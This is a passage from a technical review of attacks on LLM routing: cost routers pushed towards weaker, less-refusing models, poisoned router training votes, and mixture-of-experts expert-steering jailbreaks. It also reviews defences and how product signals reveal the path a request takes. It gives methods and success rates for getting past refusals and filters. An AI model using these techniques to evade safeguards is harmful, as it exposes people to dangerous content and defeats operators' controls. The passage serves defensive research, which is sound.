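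David and Fomin raised the figure to 91% by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify it. The system takes the probe's reading at that point and then discards the instruction, so the answer the user gets doesn't change. Asking the model to sort messages into meaningless classes called A and B worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The average gain across all the datasets was smaller, at 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose probe already had little room to improve. The experiments covered jailbreaks and planted instructions in general, and didn't test encoded text separately.

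Probes can also fail when a prompt's length is unfamiliar. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts about hacking generalised poorly to long ones. New probe designs largely fixed this, and Google now uses such probes in its Gemini products. But the designs did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Neither cipher study tested its probes against such attackers, so the high scores on unfamiliar ciphers apply only to people who chose a code without trying to fool the probe.

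## Can a model router be pushed towards a weaker model?

A cost router scores only a request's difficulty, so an attacker can make a harmful request look easy without hiding its subject. This helps the attacker if the cheap model refuses less often than the expensive one.

### How a cost router chooses

Most research on these attacks tests RouteLLM, an open-source set of routers that choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. For each query q, a router estimates P(q), the probability that the strong model would answer better than the weak one. It sends q to the strong model if

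P(q) ≥ α

and to the weak model otherwise. Raising the threshold α saves money by sending more queries to the weak model.

The estimates rest on about 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question, and 120,000 synthetic comparisons. Four routers use this data in different ways:

- The similarity router looks up earlier questions that resemble the new one. It works out how often the strong model won on them, giving the closest matches the most weight.
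- The matrix factorisation router represents the query and each model as lists of numbers and combines them into a predicted quality score for each model. It then converts the difference between the two scores into a probability.
- The BERT router uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the chances of a strong win, a tie and a weak win. If these are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, then P(q) is 0.4.
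- The language-model router, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, predicts how good the weak model's answer would be on a scale from 1 to 5. P(q) is the probability of a score below 4.

These estimates reflect harm only indirectly, through voters' preferences between answers. Some voters may well have preferred a weak model that answered a dangerous question to a strong one that refused it. Those votes would train a router to send such questions to the weak model.

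### Harmful requests that reach the weak model unaided

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, gave three of these routers 50 harmful prompts without trying to influence the route. GPT-4o was the strong model and Mistral-7B the weak one. The matrix factorisation router sent only 4% of the prompts to GPT-4o, the BERT router 8% and the language-model router 48%. Mistral-7B complied with all the plainly worded prompts and GPT-4o with none, so a system using the matrix factorisation router would have given harmful answers to about 96% of them.

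Two commercial routers from Amazon differed just as widely. One chose between a small and a large Llama model and sent about 69% of the harmful prompts to the large one. The other chose between Anthropic models and sent 10% to the stronger one. Sending few harmful prompts to the stronger model matters only if the weaker model refuses fewer of them, which isn't true of every pair.

The routers seemed to rely on a query's category more than its difficulty. The matrix factorisation router sent even trivial coding and maths questions to GPT-4o, and adding maths or coding keywords to other queries changed the route 98% of the time on average. Harmful prompts apparently fell into a category that the router treated as easy. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of the 48 harmful prompts the router sent to Mistral-7B closely resembled examples in the router's training data, and raised the possibility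 of a planted backdoor. The same pattern could have arisen without a backdoor if voters preferred compliance to refusal.

### Changing the route with added text

In January 2025, Shafran and colleagues named the general problem "control plane integrity". They use "control plane", a term from computer networking, for the software that decides which models to use. A control plane has integrity if adversarial queries can't subvert its decisions.

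Researchers attacked the four RouteLLM routers by placing a short string of meaningless text before each query. They used an automated search, with access to a router's scores, to look for strings that would work on any query. Depending on the router and the type of question, the strings moved between 73% and 100% of the queries that would have gone to the weak model to the strong one. Strings found on one router still moved about 70% of such queries, on average, when used on another. The answers were usually no worse, because the models mostly ignored the added text.

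Results on commercial routers varied more. On Unify, the strings moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's queries to the strong model and raised the total cost by a factor of 1.7. On NotDiamond, they moved only 15% to 21%. OpenRouter normally sent nearly everything to Llama 3 70B, but nine of the 40 strings made it send every query to GPT-4o, which cost more than eight times as much.

*Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that also pushes queries towards the expensive model. The attacker imitates a hidden router with a combination of open ones, searches for text that fools the imitation, and adds that text to the end of the query. The paper reports large increases in the use of expensive models on both open and commercial systems.

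An attacker who wants fewer refusals will often need the router to choose the weaker model. Shafran and colleagues also tested this, by searching for strings that lowered the router's score. The ranges below cover three sets of ordinary questions.

| Router | Moved up, when that was the aim | Moved down, when that was the aim | Moved up by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 90–100% | 9–48% | 0–8% |
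| Matrix factorisation | 78–100% | 67–78% | 0–1% |
| BERT | 100% | 29–80% | 0% |
| Language model | 73–95% | 1–5% | 21–55% |

The attack could push queries towards the weaker model on three of the routers, though less reliably than it could push them towards the stronger one. On the language-model router, attempts to push queries towards the weaker model mostly pushed them towards the stronger one.

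### Testing the effect on safety

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts rerouting attacks by three aims. In cost escalation, the attacker sends easy queries to the expensive model to waste the operator's money. In quality hijacking, the attacker sends hard queries to the weak model so that users get worse answers. In a safety bypass, the attacker sends a harmful request to a model that is less likely to refuse it.

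For the first two aims, the researchers assume an attacker who intercepts other people's queries and adds text to them. That attacker could do a lot of damage without targeting the router, so planting text in a web page or shared document may be the more realistic method. Still, the added text can greatly reduce answer quality. On the matrix factorisation router, it cut the system's score on school maths problems from 38.0 to 15.1.

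An attacker who wants to bypass safety measures doesn't need to intercept anything, because he writes the harmful query himself. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of attack with 50 harmful questions, each used directly and in four jailbroken versions, for a total of 250 prompts. The strong model was GPT-4o, and the weak one was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023. A separate classifier decided whether each answer was harmful. The researchers set each router's threshold so that about half the prompts went to each model before the attack.

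The attacks used three levels of access to the router. Some used its scores, some used readable text written without querying it, and one attack on the language-model router used its internals. The readable-text attacks weren't fully independent of the routers, because the researchers used the same four routers to choose the example questions on which the text was based.

| Router | Attack | Rerouting success | Share sent to weak model | Harmful answers, before → after |
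|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | Scores | 92.4% | 96.2% | 42.8% → 73.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | Readable text | 62.6% | 81.3% | 42.8% → 63.7% |
| Similarity | Scores | 44.8% | 72.6% | 45.2% → 58.9% |
| Similarity | Readable text | 10.2% | 53.3% | 45.2% → 46.7% |
| BERT | Scores | 23.4% | 61.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% |
| BERT | Readable text | 13.5% | 54.0% | 45.2% → 47.3% |
| Language model | Readable text | 35.8% | 67.0% | 40.4% → 50.8% |
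| Language model | Scores | 8.7% | 47.8% | 40.4% → 39.5% |
| Language model | Internals | 5.5% | 46.6% | 40.4% → 39.0% |

Rerouting success here is the share of prompts meant for the strong model that the attack moved to the weak model. The nine rates average 33%. The paper's conclusion gives an average above 80%, which can't be the average for the safety test and probably refers to attacks that raise costs.

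Direct questions and short, readable jailbreaks were also easier to reroute than long templates or unreadable text. The attack hardly changed how the BERT and similarity routers handled one jailbreak that wraps the question in nested fictional scenes. If an attacker also needs to jailbreak the weak model, the rerouting text and the jailbreak text may therefore interfere with each other.

### Where the extra harm comes from

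Without any router, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76%. If a share w of the prompts goes to Mixtral, and the route has no connection with how well a prompt works on either model, the expected rate of harmful answers is

76w + 10.4(1 − w) = 10.4 + 65.6w percent.

The strongest attack on the matrix factorisation router sent 96.2% of the prompts to Mixtral. For this attack, the formula predicts 10.4 + 65.6 × 0.962 ≈ 73.5%, and the measured rate was 73.4%. For the readable text, it predicts 63.7%, exactly as measured. The predictions for the other seven attacks are within four percentage points of the measured rates.

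The added text therefore did little to jailbreak the models directly. Nearly all the extra harmful answers came from sending more prompts to Mixtral, whose rate of harmful answers was 65.6 points higher than the other model's. The formula also gives the harm the router adds without an attack. Sending half the prompts to Mixtral raised harmful answers from 10.4% to 42.8%, a slightly larger increase than the attack then caused.

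The same attack would do much less harm if the weak model were safer. Suppose the strong model gave harmful answers to 2% of prompts and the weak one to 6%. Rerouting that raised the weak model's share of prompts from 50% to 96.2% would raise the overall rate of harmful answers only from 4% to 5.8%. Azime and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B showed that cheap models differ a lot in safety.

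The threshold in the experiment was also unusual, because a real operator would set it using ordinary traffic instead of harmful prompts. On the matrix factorisation router, the median harmful prompt scored 0.10, while the medians for three sets of ordinary questions were between 0.16 and 0.26. The pattern was the same on the BERT router. With a threshold tuned on those ordinary questions, both routers would send more than half of the harmful prompts to the weak model even without an attack, as Kassem and colleagues found. An attack would then have fewer harmful prompts left to redirect, but only because the system was already less safe.

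### Why it is harder to push a request down

Added text tends to make a query look more complex to the router. In tests by Shafran and colleagues, even random tokens moved between 6% and 97% of the weak model's queries to the strong model. An attacker who wants to lower the router's score so that a query goes to the weak model must first overcome this effect.

The language-model router shows the problem most clearly. In the safety test, the attack based on this router's scores moved about 9% of the strong model's prompts to the weak model, but the figures imply that it also moved about 13% of the weak model's prompts to the strong one. The weak model ended up with fewer prompts than before. Zhang and colleagues examined the router's internal activations and found that easy questions with added text resembled complex questions more than they resembled other easy ones.

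Readable text partly avoids the difficulty because it contains fewer rare words and strange combinations. It was the only kind that worked reasonably well against the language-model router, succeeding 35.8% of the time.

The matrix factorisation router is an exception to the general pattern. Of the four routers, it was the hardest to push towards the strong model on multiple-choice questions and the easiest to push towards the weak model almost everywhere. Plain instructions to treat a query as complex sometimes had the opposite effect and pushed it towards the weak model. On school maths problems, each of the four instructions that Shafran and colleagues tried made it send every query meant for the strong model to the weak one.

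These experiments only added text to queries. An attacker who rewrites the whole request could also remove whatever makes it look difficult, so the low success rates on some routers may underestimate how often such an attack would succeed.

### The report about GPT-5's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Later that month, the security company Adversa AI announced a "fatal flaw" in the design, saying that a few words in a request could send it to a cheaper, less secure model and so bypass ChatGPT's safety measures (*PROMISQROUTE*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues cite this as a practical case in which an attacker got an answer to a harmful query by putting a short everyday phrase before it.

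The mechanism is plausible, since plain instructions easily changed where the matrix factorisation router sent queries. But getting an answer instead of a refusal doesn't prove that the route changed. The phrase might simply have jailbroken the same model. The same request may also be refused once and answered the next time, because a model's answers vary.

A tester could separate these explanations by sending the same requests many times, with and without the phrase, both through ChatGPT and directly to each model behind the router. If the phrase made neither model more compliant but sent more requests to the weaker one, the router would be responsible. The mixture calculation provides this kind of evidence for RouteLLM. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the test on GPT-5, so their measurements don't confirm Adversa AI's claim. The claim is best treated as a credible warning about a type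 of design, with an unknown success rate.

OpenAI has also replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times since the report, and the cheaper ones now have their own monitors. If ChatGPT moved a request from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6 Luna today, the request would skip the topic gates built on activation probes, but the older topic gate would still check it. The 2025 result therefore doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed now.

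### Poisoning a router during training

An attacker can also influence a router before it is deployed, because anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena and routers learn from those votes. In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who submits questions containing a hidden marker and always votes for the strong model. A router trained on these votes may learn to send any query with the marker to the strong model, however easy the query is.

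The researchers poisoned 10% of the data, choosing the questions on which the strong model had the smallest advantage. The marker then worked 85.9% of the time on the matrix factorisation router and 97.9% on the language-model router. On queries without the marker, accuracy fell by 0.2% for the matrix factorisation router, which an operator would be unlikely to notice, and by 4.8% for the language-model router, which might attract attention.

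A short marker never worked on the similarity router, and a longer one worked 1.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the router's lack of trained parameters, and conclude that such routers are more robust in general. That conclusion doesn't extend to text added after deployment, which Shafran and colleagues used to move at least 90% of the weak model's queries to the stronger model on the same kind of router.

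Ten per cent is also a lot of data for an outsider to control. Lin and colleagues' collection contains about 38,500 questions, so an attacker would have to poison nearly 4,000 entries. Part of the collection came from a GPT-4 judge instead of human voters, so an attacker couldn't influence that part by voting.

In every poisoning experiment, the goal was to make the router choose the strong model. An attacker could presumably reverse the votes and teach it to choose the weak one. This might be easier than misleading a router that has already been trained, because a marker that the router has learned to associate with the weak model doesn't have to look simple. The reported success rates are not estimates for that attack, but they are a good reason for operators to check where their training votes come from.

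### Detecting the added text

An operator can screen queries for suspicious text before they reach the router. In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, a filter based on perplexity (how improbable a text is) caught 97% of altered queries while wrongly flagging 3% of normal ones. When the attacker searched for strings with ordinary perplexity, the filter caught none at the same threshold. The new strings were somewhat less effective but still rerouted more than half of the weak model's queries in every test.

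Zhang and colleagues' detector, also called RerouteGuard, uses a small language model trained to predict whether two queries are of the same kind. The detector compares each new query with four normal ones and blocks the new query if most comparisons suggest that it contains rerouting text. The check takes about nine milliseconds, compared with 40 for the fastest of the four routers.

The detector identified over 99% of rerouting attempts in tests on ordinary questions. Other defences did much worse. Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, performed about as well as guessing on these harmless questions. Meta's Prompt Guard caught most of the attacks but also flagged nearly every normal query. A majority vote among the four routers didn't help, since the same added text worked on several of them at once.

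Zhang and colleagues report an average false positive rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. On a separate set of genuinely complex questions, the detector misclassified about 4%. Even rates this low matter because rerouting attacks are probably rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a false positive rate of 2.5% would block about 250 innocent requests for every attack the detector caught.

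The researchers tested attackers who adapted to the detector. Attackers who could see the detector's and router's scores, and searched for text that satisfied both, never succeeded. Those with access to the internals succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without a detector. The first result is encouraging for an operator who keeps the detector private, but it covers only one way of balancing the two goals. The researchers also didn't adapt the readable-text attack, which had worked best against the language-model router in the safety test.

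The developers also didn't test the detector on the 250 harmful prompts. They used simple questions to train it to recognize normal queries, because they were designing for attacks that raise costs. It may flag a long jailbreak even without rerouting text, which would help the defender, but it might miss a short harmful question with a natural opening. The detection rate of over 99% therefore applies to ordinary questions with added text, and the detector's performance against a safety bypass hasn't been measured.

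## Can routing inside a mixture-of-experts model be turned against its safety training?

The router inside a mixture-of-experts model selects a few experts for each token, unlike the routers that choose between whole models. If a model's refusals depend on particular experts, an attacker might find text that sends tokens to other experts, so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have reported success rates of about 70% with this approach on open models, and lower rates against commercial services. They disagree about how much of a model's safety depends on the router.

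### How a router selects experts

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In an ordinary model, each layer has one large network, called a feed-forward network, that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router. If x is the list of numbers that represents a token at some layer, the layer works in four steps:

1. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix, which gives a score for each expert.
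2. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. It keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities, and the others don't run.
4. Each selected expert processes x, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher probabilities.

As a formula, the output is

y = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts,

where fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and wᵢ is its weight. Some models use the probabilities as weights, while others rescale them so that the k weights add up to 1. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router selects.

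This invented layer has four experts, keeps the top two, and rescales their weights. Each expert outputs a single number instead of the long list a real one would produce, and a higher total makes a refusal more likely.

| Expert | Score | Probability | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 57% | 0.73 | 1 |
| B | 1.0 | 21% | 0.27 | 6 |
| C | 0.9 | 19% | not selected | −2 |
| D | −1.0 | 3% | not selected | 0 |

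The layer's output is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 6, or about 2.3. Suppose some extra words in the prompt lower B's score from 1.0 to 0.8. C now ranks second and replaces B, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the output drops to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.25. A small change in one score has removed the expert that contributed most to a refusal. One swap would rarely matter this much in a real model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts in each of 48 layers and selects eight per layer, so it makes 384 selections for every token.

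An expert router usually learns along with the rest of the model to predict text well while running few experts. Unlike a gate, it isn't trained on examples of what to flag, it has no category for harmful requests, and no stronger check depends on its choice. Later safety training can change the router too, so it may come to affect refusals even though nobody designed it to.

### Switching experts off

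*SAFEx* (2025) provides early evidence that refusals depend on a few experts. The researchers recorded which experts four open models used most on harmful requests and on jailbroken versions of them. If an expert ranked highly on the plain requests but not on the jailbroken ones, they treated it as a likely source of refusals and stopped the router from selecting it.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Refusal rate under a jailbreak instead |
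|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

Disabling fewer than 1% of the experts lowered the refusal rate by about 20 percentage points on every model. On Qwen3, disabling 15 experts chosen by a cruder method lowered the rate by only 7 points, so the choice of experts mattered. But all four models still refused more than half of the requests, so the disabled experts can't be the only source of refusals.

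An attack can also lower the refusal rate without giving the attacker useful answers. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the SAFEx method to five open models. The method produced harmful text for 28.9% of requests, but the text was coherent and specific for only 6.6% of requests. The models' average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.9% to 45.4%, so the disabled experts evidently mattered for much more than safety.

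*SAFEx* also argues that mixture-of-experts models are more fragile than ordinary ones. A jailbreak lowered refusals by 48.4 points on Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points on an ordinary Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. But the ordinary model uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of design from the effect of size.

### Running fewer experts to save money

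Refusals can weaken even when nobody is attacking the router. Operators sometimes lower k, the number of experts used per token, to make a model faster, and they usually check only whether it stays accurate. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with about two thirds of the usual experts per token, using 472 harmful requests placed inside a published jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse.

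On Qwen1.5-MoE, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. It rose by 9.5 points on OLMoE, a small open research model, and by 6.6 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. MMLU scores fell by less than two points, so an operator who tested only accuracy would have missed the problem. The other six models showed no significant increase, and two of them became safer.

None of the three affected models rescales the remaining weights, so removing experts also weakens the layer's combined output. This may partly explain the result, but two other models that don't rescale the weights showed no significant increase.

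Most of the damage occurred while the model read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. Potraghloo and colleagues therefore ran all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. On the three affected models, this kept the change in harmful answers between −2.1 and +1.3 points and preserved at least 85% of the speed gain at small batch sizes. An attacker trying to influence refusals through routing probably has to do it early in the answer too.

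### Do refusals and harmful answers use different experts?

In *RouteHijack*, Xu, Belguith and colleagues (2026) ran a model on the same harmful request twice, once with a refusal as the answer and once with a harmful answer, and compared the experts it selected. They concluded that a small subset of experts is much more active during refusals.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison and emphasised how little changed. For each layer, they counted how many of the eight most-used experts were the same in both runs. As a control, they compared refusals to two different harmful requests. The last column multiplies the average difference per layer by the number of layers.

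| Model | Shared experts, refusal and harmful answer | Shared experts, two different refusals | Experts that differ between refusal and harmful answer, all layers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.92 of 8 | 5.34 of 8 | about 2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 of 8 | 5.79 of 8 | about 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 of 8 | 6.71 of 8 | about 39 |

Changing the request altered which experts the model selected more than changing the answer from a refusal to compliance did. Changing the task altered the selection much more. When Zhang and colleagues added a prefix that induces refusals to both coding and translation requests, the two groups shared only 2.93 of their top eight experts. They conclude that routing mostly follows a request's topic.

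These averages don't rule out a small set of important experts. On Qwen3, about 39 of the most-used experts differed between refusal and compliance, and *SAFEx* lowered refusals by disabling only 12 experts. The router's probabilities also varied somewhat with intent. Rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones on the same topic shifted the probabilities about 40% as much as switching between unrelated harmful requests did. This estimate is rough because the paper lists only seven such pairs.

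An expert can also be active during refusals without causing them. To test for a causal role, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, calculated the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts, then subtracted it while three open models ran. When they calculated the difference from a whole layer's activations, the models answered 66% to 94% of harmful requests. Using a single expert's output instead achieved 78% of that effect on average.

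However, the experts that the router favoured on harmful prompts worked better than randomly chosen experts only on GPT-OSS 20B, not on Mixtral or OLMoE. Single-expert interventions were also weaker when Marbut and colleagues applied them at the layer that worked best for the whole-layer method, and weaker still when the model had standing safety instructions. Some of the refusal signal therefore seems to bypass the experts, and may come from the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that combines information from different tokens.

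### Attacks that require control of the model

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can change its router or experts directly. *Large Language Lobotomy* (2026) describes one such attack, expert silencing, which turns off experts linked to refusals. Like the SAFEx method, it requires control over how the model runs, so a customer who can only send text to a commercial service can't use it.

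Zhang and colleagues developed RASET, an attack that leaves the router's parameters alone and retrains five to eight experts across the whole model, less than 1% of its parameters. They chose experts that the router used more for harmful instructions than for ordinary ones. Across five models, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 3.1% to 78.6%, and 50.5% got one that was coherent and specific. With the best competing method, which forces the router to use or avoid particular experts, 12.9% got a coherent and specific harmful answer.

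The selection of experts mattered here too. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RASET scored 61.5% on the stricter measure, while retraining the same number of randomly chosen experts scored 8.2%. Retraining all the experts scored 68.5% but reduced the MMLU score from 58.3% to 15.2%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

These attacks probably add little to the practical danger from open weights, because anyone who has the weights can already remove refusals with ordinary fine-tuning. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 300 harmful examples, and the models then complied with 53% to 94% of harmful requests. Attacks that target a model's experts are more useful as evidence about how refusals work.

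### Attacks through the input alone

A customer of a commercial service can change only the prompt. To influence expert selection, he can take an open model from the same family, find which experts are active when it refuses, and search for added text that makes the router select others. He then sends that text to the service with a harmful request. Two papers described attacks of this kind in May 2026. Xu and colleagues developed RouteHijack, and Fei, He and colleagues developed Misrouter.

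| Attack | Target | Success rate for comparison | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteHijack | Seven open models | 7.1% without the attack | 69.3% |
| RouteHijack, transferred | Five related versions of the open models | 27.7% without the attack | 61.2% |
| RouteHijack, transferred | Three models that also process images | 2.5% without the attack | 38.7% |
| Misrouter plus another jailbreak | Six commercial services | 20.8% for other jailbreaks | 39.7% |

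RouteHijack worked about three times as often as an earlier automated attack that tries only to change the model's output. The added text reduced scores on five language benchmarks by 1.3% on average, much less than disabling experts did.

It isn't clear how much of this success comes from routing. RouteHijack's search favours text that steers tokens away from experts linked to refusals, but it also favours text that directly discourages the model from starting with a refusal. That direct discouragement could make the attack succeed even where routing hardly changes.

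Its transfer results cover a fairly easy case. The related versions come from the same open model, so each expert probably has a similar function across them. These versions also answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests before the attack.

Misrouter's targets were more realistic, including services from OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. A service could differ from the open model in its size, number of experts, safety training and filters. Fei and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it contained enough harmful detail, so vague replies don't inflate the 39.7% figure. They also steered tokens towards experts that are active on many harmless questions, because avoiding refusals was of little use if the answers were poor.

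But the 39.7% is for Misrouter combined with another jailbreak, and the 20.8% is an average over several input-only jailbreaks, so the difference doesn't show how much Misrouter added. Fei and colleagues also couldn't observe which experts the services selected. They confirmed on open models that their text changed the routing as intended, and they suggest that the attack transfers because routing is simpler than writing an answer. That is plausible, but the experts in an open model can't be matched one-to-one with those in a service that has a different number, so the text may work there partly for some more general reason.

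### Does the router or the expert carry safety?

RASET shows that an attacker can remove refusals by retraining experts, without changing the router's parameters. The router still selected some different experts after the retraining. On harmful requests, the model kept an average of 5.66 of its top eight experts, compared with about seven on coding and translation tasks. Retraining an expert changes the input to later layers, so a router with fixed parameters may make different choices.

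Zhang and colleagues also tested RASET against a defence that penalises changes in routing during fine-tuning. On three models, the defence reduced the rate of coherent, specific harmful answers from 61.2% to 46.2%, but the router still sent requests to experts that RASET could retrain.

The strongest evidence that routing matters comes from Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They used two methods to train OLMoE to refuse jailbroken requests. Ordinary safety training updated all the parameters, while their method, RASA, trained selected experts and the router in separate steps. They then made each trained model use the original model's expert selections while it read the prompt. The table gives the share of jailbroken requests that got a safe response.

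| Jailbreak | Before training | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, original selections | RASA | RASA, original selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the original expert selections reversed between half and three quarters of the improvement from ordinary training. Liang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut, because the model had partly learned to send jailbroken requests to safer experts, leaving the unsafe experts largely unchanged. The RASA model lost much less, but its test was also milder because training had changed its routing five to nine times less.

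A developer can make a model's safety depend almost entirely on its router. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes a model designed so that its experts retain harmful knowledge while the router learns to combine them safely. Without the router, the individual experts' safety scores averaged 2.8%.

These results are compatible. Refusing a request may require both suitable experts and a router that selects them, in which case an attacker can succeed by interfering with either. RASET could therefore succeed even if routing matters to refusal. Routing attacks could also work on a router that doesn't recognise harm. How much the experts and the router each contribute seems to depend on the model and its safety training.

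### Expert selection and language

Routing also varies with language. Marbut and colleagues cite earlier work on open models in which tokens in different languages tended to go to particular experts. This could explain the refusal gaps between languages. If safety training in English mainly changes the experts that English text uses, a request in Zulu might reach experts that the training changed less.

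This remains a hypothesis, because the evidence on language concerns ordinary text rather than refusals. A researcher could test it by giving a model the same harmful requests in English and Zulu, then routing the Zulu ones through the experts selected for English. If refusals rose while the answers stayed fluent, routing would be a likely cause of the gap. But refusals might also rise because those experts handle Zulu badly, so the researcher would need to check whether harmless Zulu requests still got good answers.

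### Defences that take routing into account

Fei and colleagues tested two defences against Misrouter, and neither effectively stopped it. One made the router favour experts linked to refusals, and the other gave weakly protected experts extra safety training. The first defence also makes the model less useful, because the few favoured experts have to process text that others would handle better.

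RASA starts from pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request the model refuses and a jailbroken version it answers. It finds the experts that are more active on the jailbroken versions and trains only those experts to refuse, with the router frozen. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat the jailbroken versions more like the plain requests. It alternates between these two steps. Liang and colleagues call the selected experts "safety-critical", but they are almost the opposite of the experts that *SAFEx* disabled, which were more active on plain requests than on jailbroken ones.

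Training on a mixture of three jailbreaks gave these results:

| Measure | OLMoE, before → after | Qwen3-30B-A3B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, range over three jailbreaks | 10–47% → 98–100% | 4–9% → 100% |
| MMLU | 38% → 42% | 74% → 81% |
| School maths problems | 62% → 71% | 94% → 92% |
| False refusals | 17% → 24% | 5% → 24% |

The models kept their general abilities, and Liang and colleagues don't treat the higher scores as real improvements. False refusals were the main drawback, especially for Qwen3, which refused nearly five times as many harmless questions as before. The test questions look like harmful ones, so the rate in everyday use would be lower. Ordinary safety training led to far more false refusals, at rates of 50% to 97%.

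The near-perfect safety scores apply to jailbreaks that were in the training mixture. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3 on the persuasion attack alone, the model gave safe responses to none of the FlipAttack requests and 6% of the DeepInception ones. They also designed an attack on OLMoE that searches for text that bypasses the retrained experts. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 60% after ordinary safety training and 12% after RASA. An extended version of RASA raised the share of safe outcomes from 20% to between 45% and 55% against an attacker who adapts over a conversation.

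Meng and colleagues propose putting the safety training in the shared experts, since the router can't skip them. Their method, SEAL, adds trainable parameters to those experts, equal to at most 0.25% of the model. The table shows how often four models complied with plain harmful requests and with jailbreaks.

| Model | Plain requests, before → after | Jailbreaks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% |
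| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% |

Average scores on five tests of ability fell by less than one point. Those tests don't measure false refusals, so they may miss a side effect like the one RASA had. SEAL was also much less effective against jailbreaks than against plain requests, although unlike RASA it wasn't trained on the jailbreaks in the test.

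On Qwen1.5-MoE, safety training worked better on the shared experts than on a similar number of parameters in ordinary experts. Using a variant of SEAL, Meng and colleagues reduced compliance with plain requests to 13.1% by training the shared experts, compared with 22.2% when they trained three ordinary experts. This supports the idea that safety training is more effective in parts of the model that always run.

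SEAL's benefit depends on the model. Qwen3.5 has a very small shared expert, and SEAL made it less safe when an attacker with access to the weights removed safety-related neurons from the ordinary experts. Under that attack, the model complied with 5.9% of plain harmful requests without SEAL and 13.2% with it. Meng and colleagues suggest that SEAL's training changed how the router used the ordinary experts, which had supplied most of the model's safety.

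## What can an attacker learn about the path taken?

An attacker can mislead a routing step much faster if he can tell which path each attempt took. For example, a pipeline might have one filter on requests and another on answers, where one wording in 100 gets past each filter, independently of the other. If the attacker learns only whether the whole attempt worked, he needs about 10,000 attempts on average. If he can tell which filter stopped him, he needs only about 200: about 100 to beat the first filter, then about 100 more to beat the second, as long as beating the second doesn't undo his success against the first.

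### How products reveal the path

Most of the signals that help an attacker also have legitimate uses. Developers who build on a model need to know which model answered, what each request cost and why a request failed.

| Signal | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Claude's apps announce a switch to another model | A classifier flagged the conversation |
| Model name | Anthropic's and Microsoft's responses include it | Which branch the request took |
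| Refusal reason | Anthropic's programming interface (API) returns a category such as "bio" | Which classifier flagged the request |
| Timing | An answer starts late | An extra check or a second model may have run |
| Price | The usage record lists each attempt | Which models ran, and in what order |
| Moderation tool | A provider offers a classifier as a separate service | How a related safeguard may judge a text |

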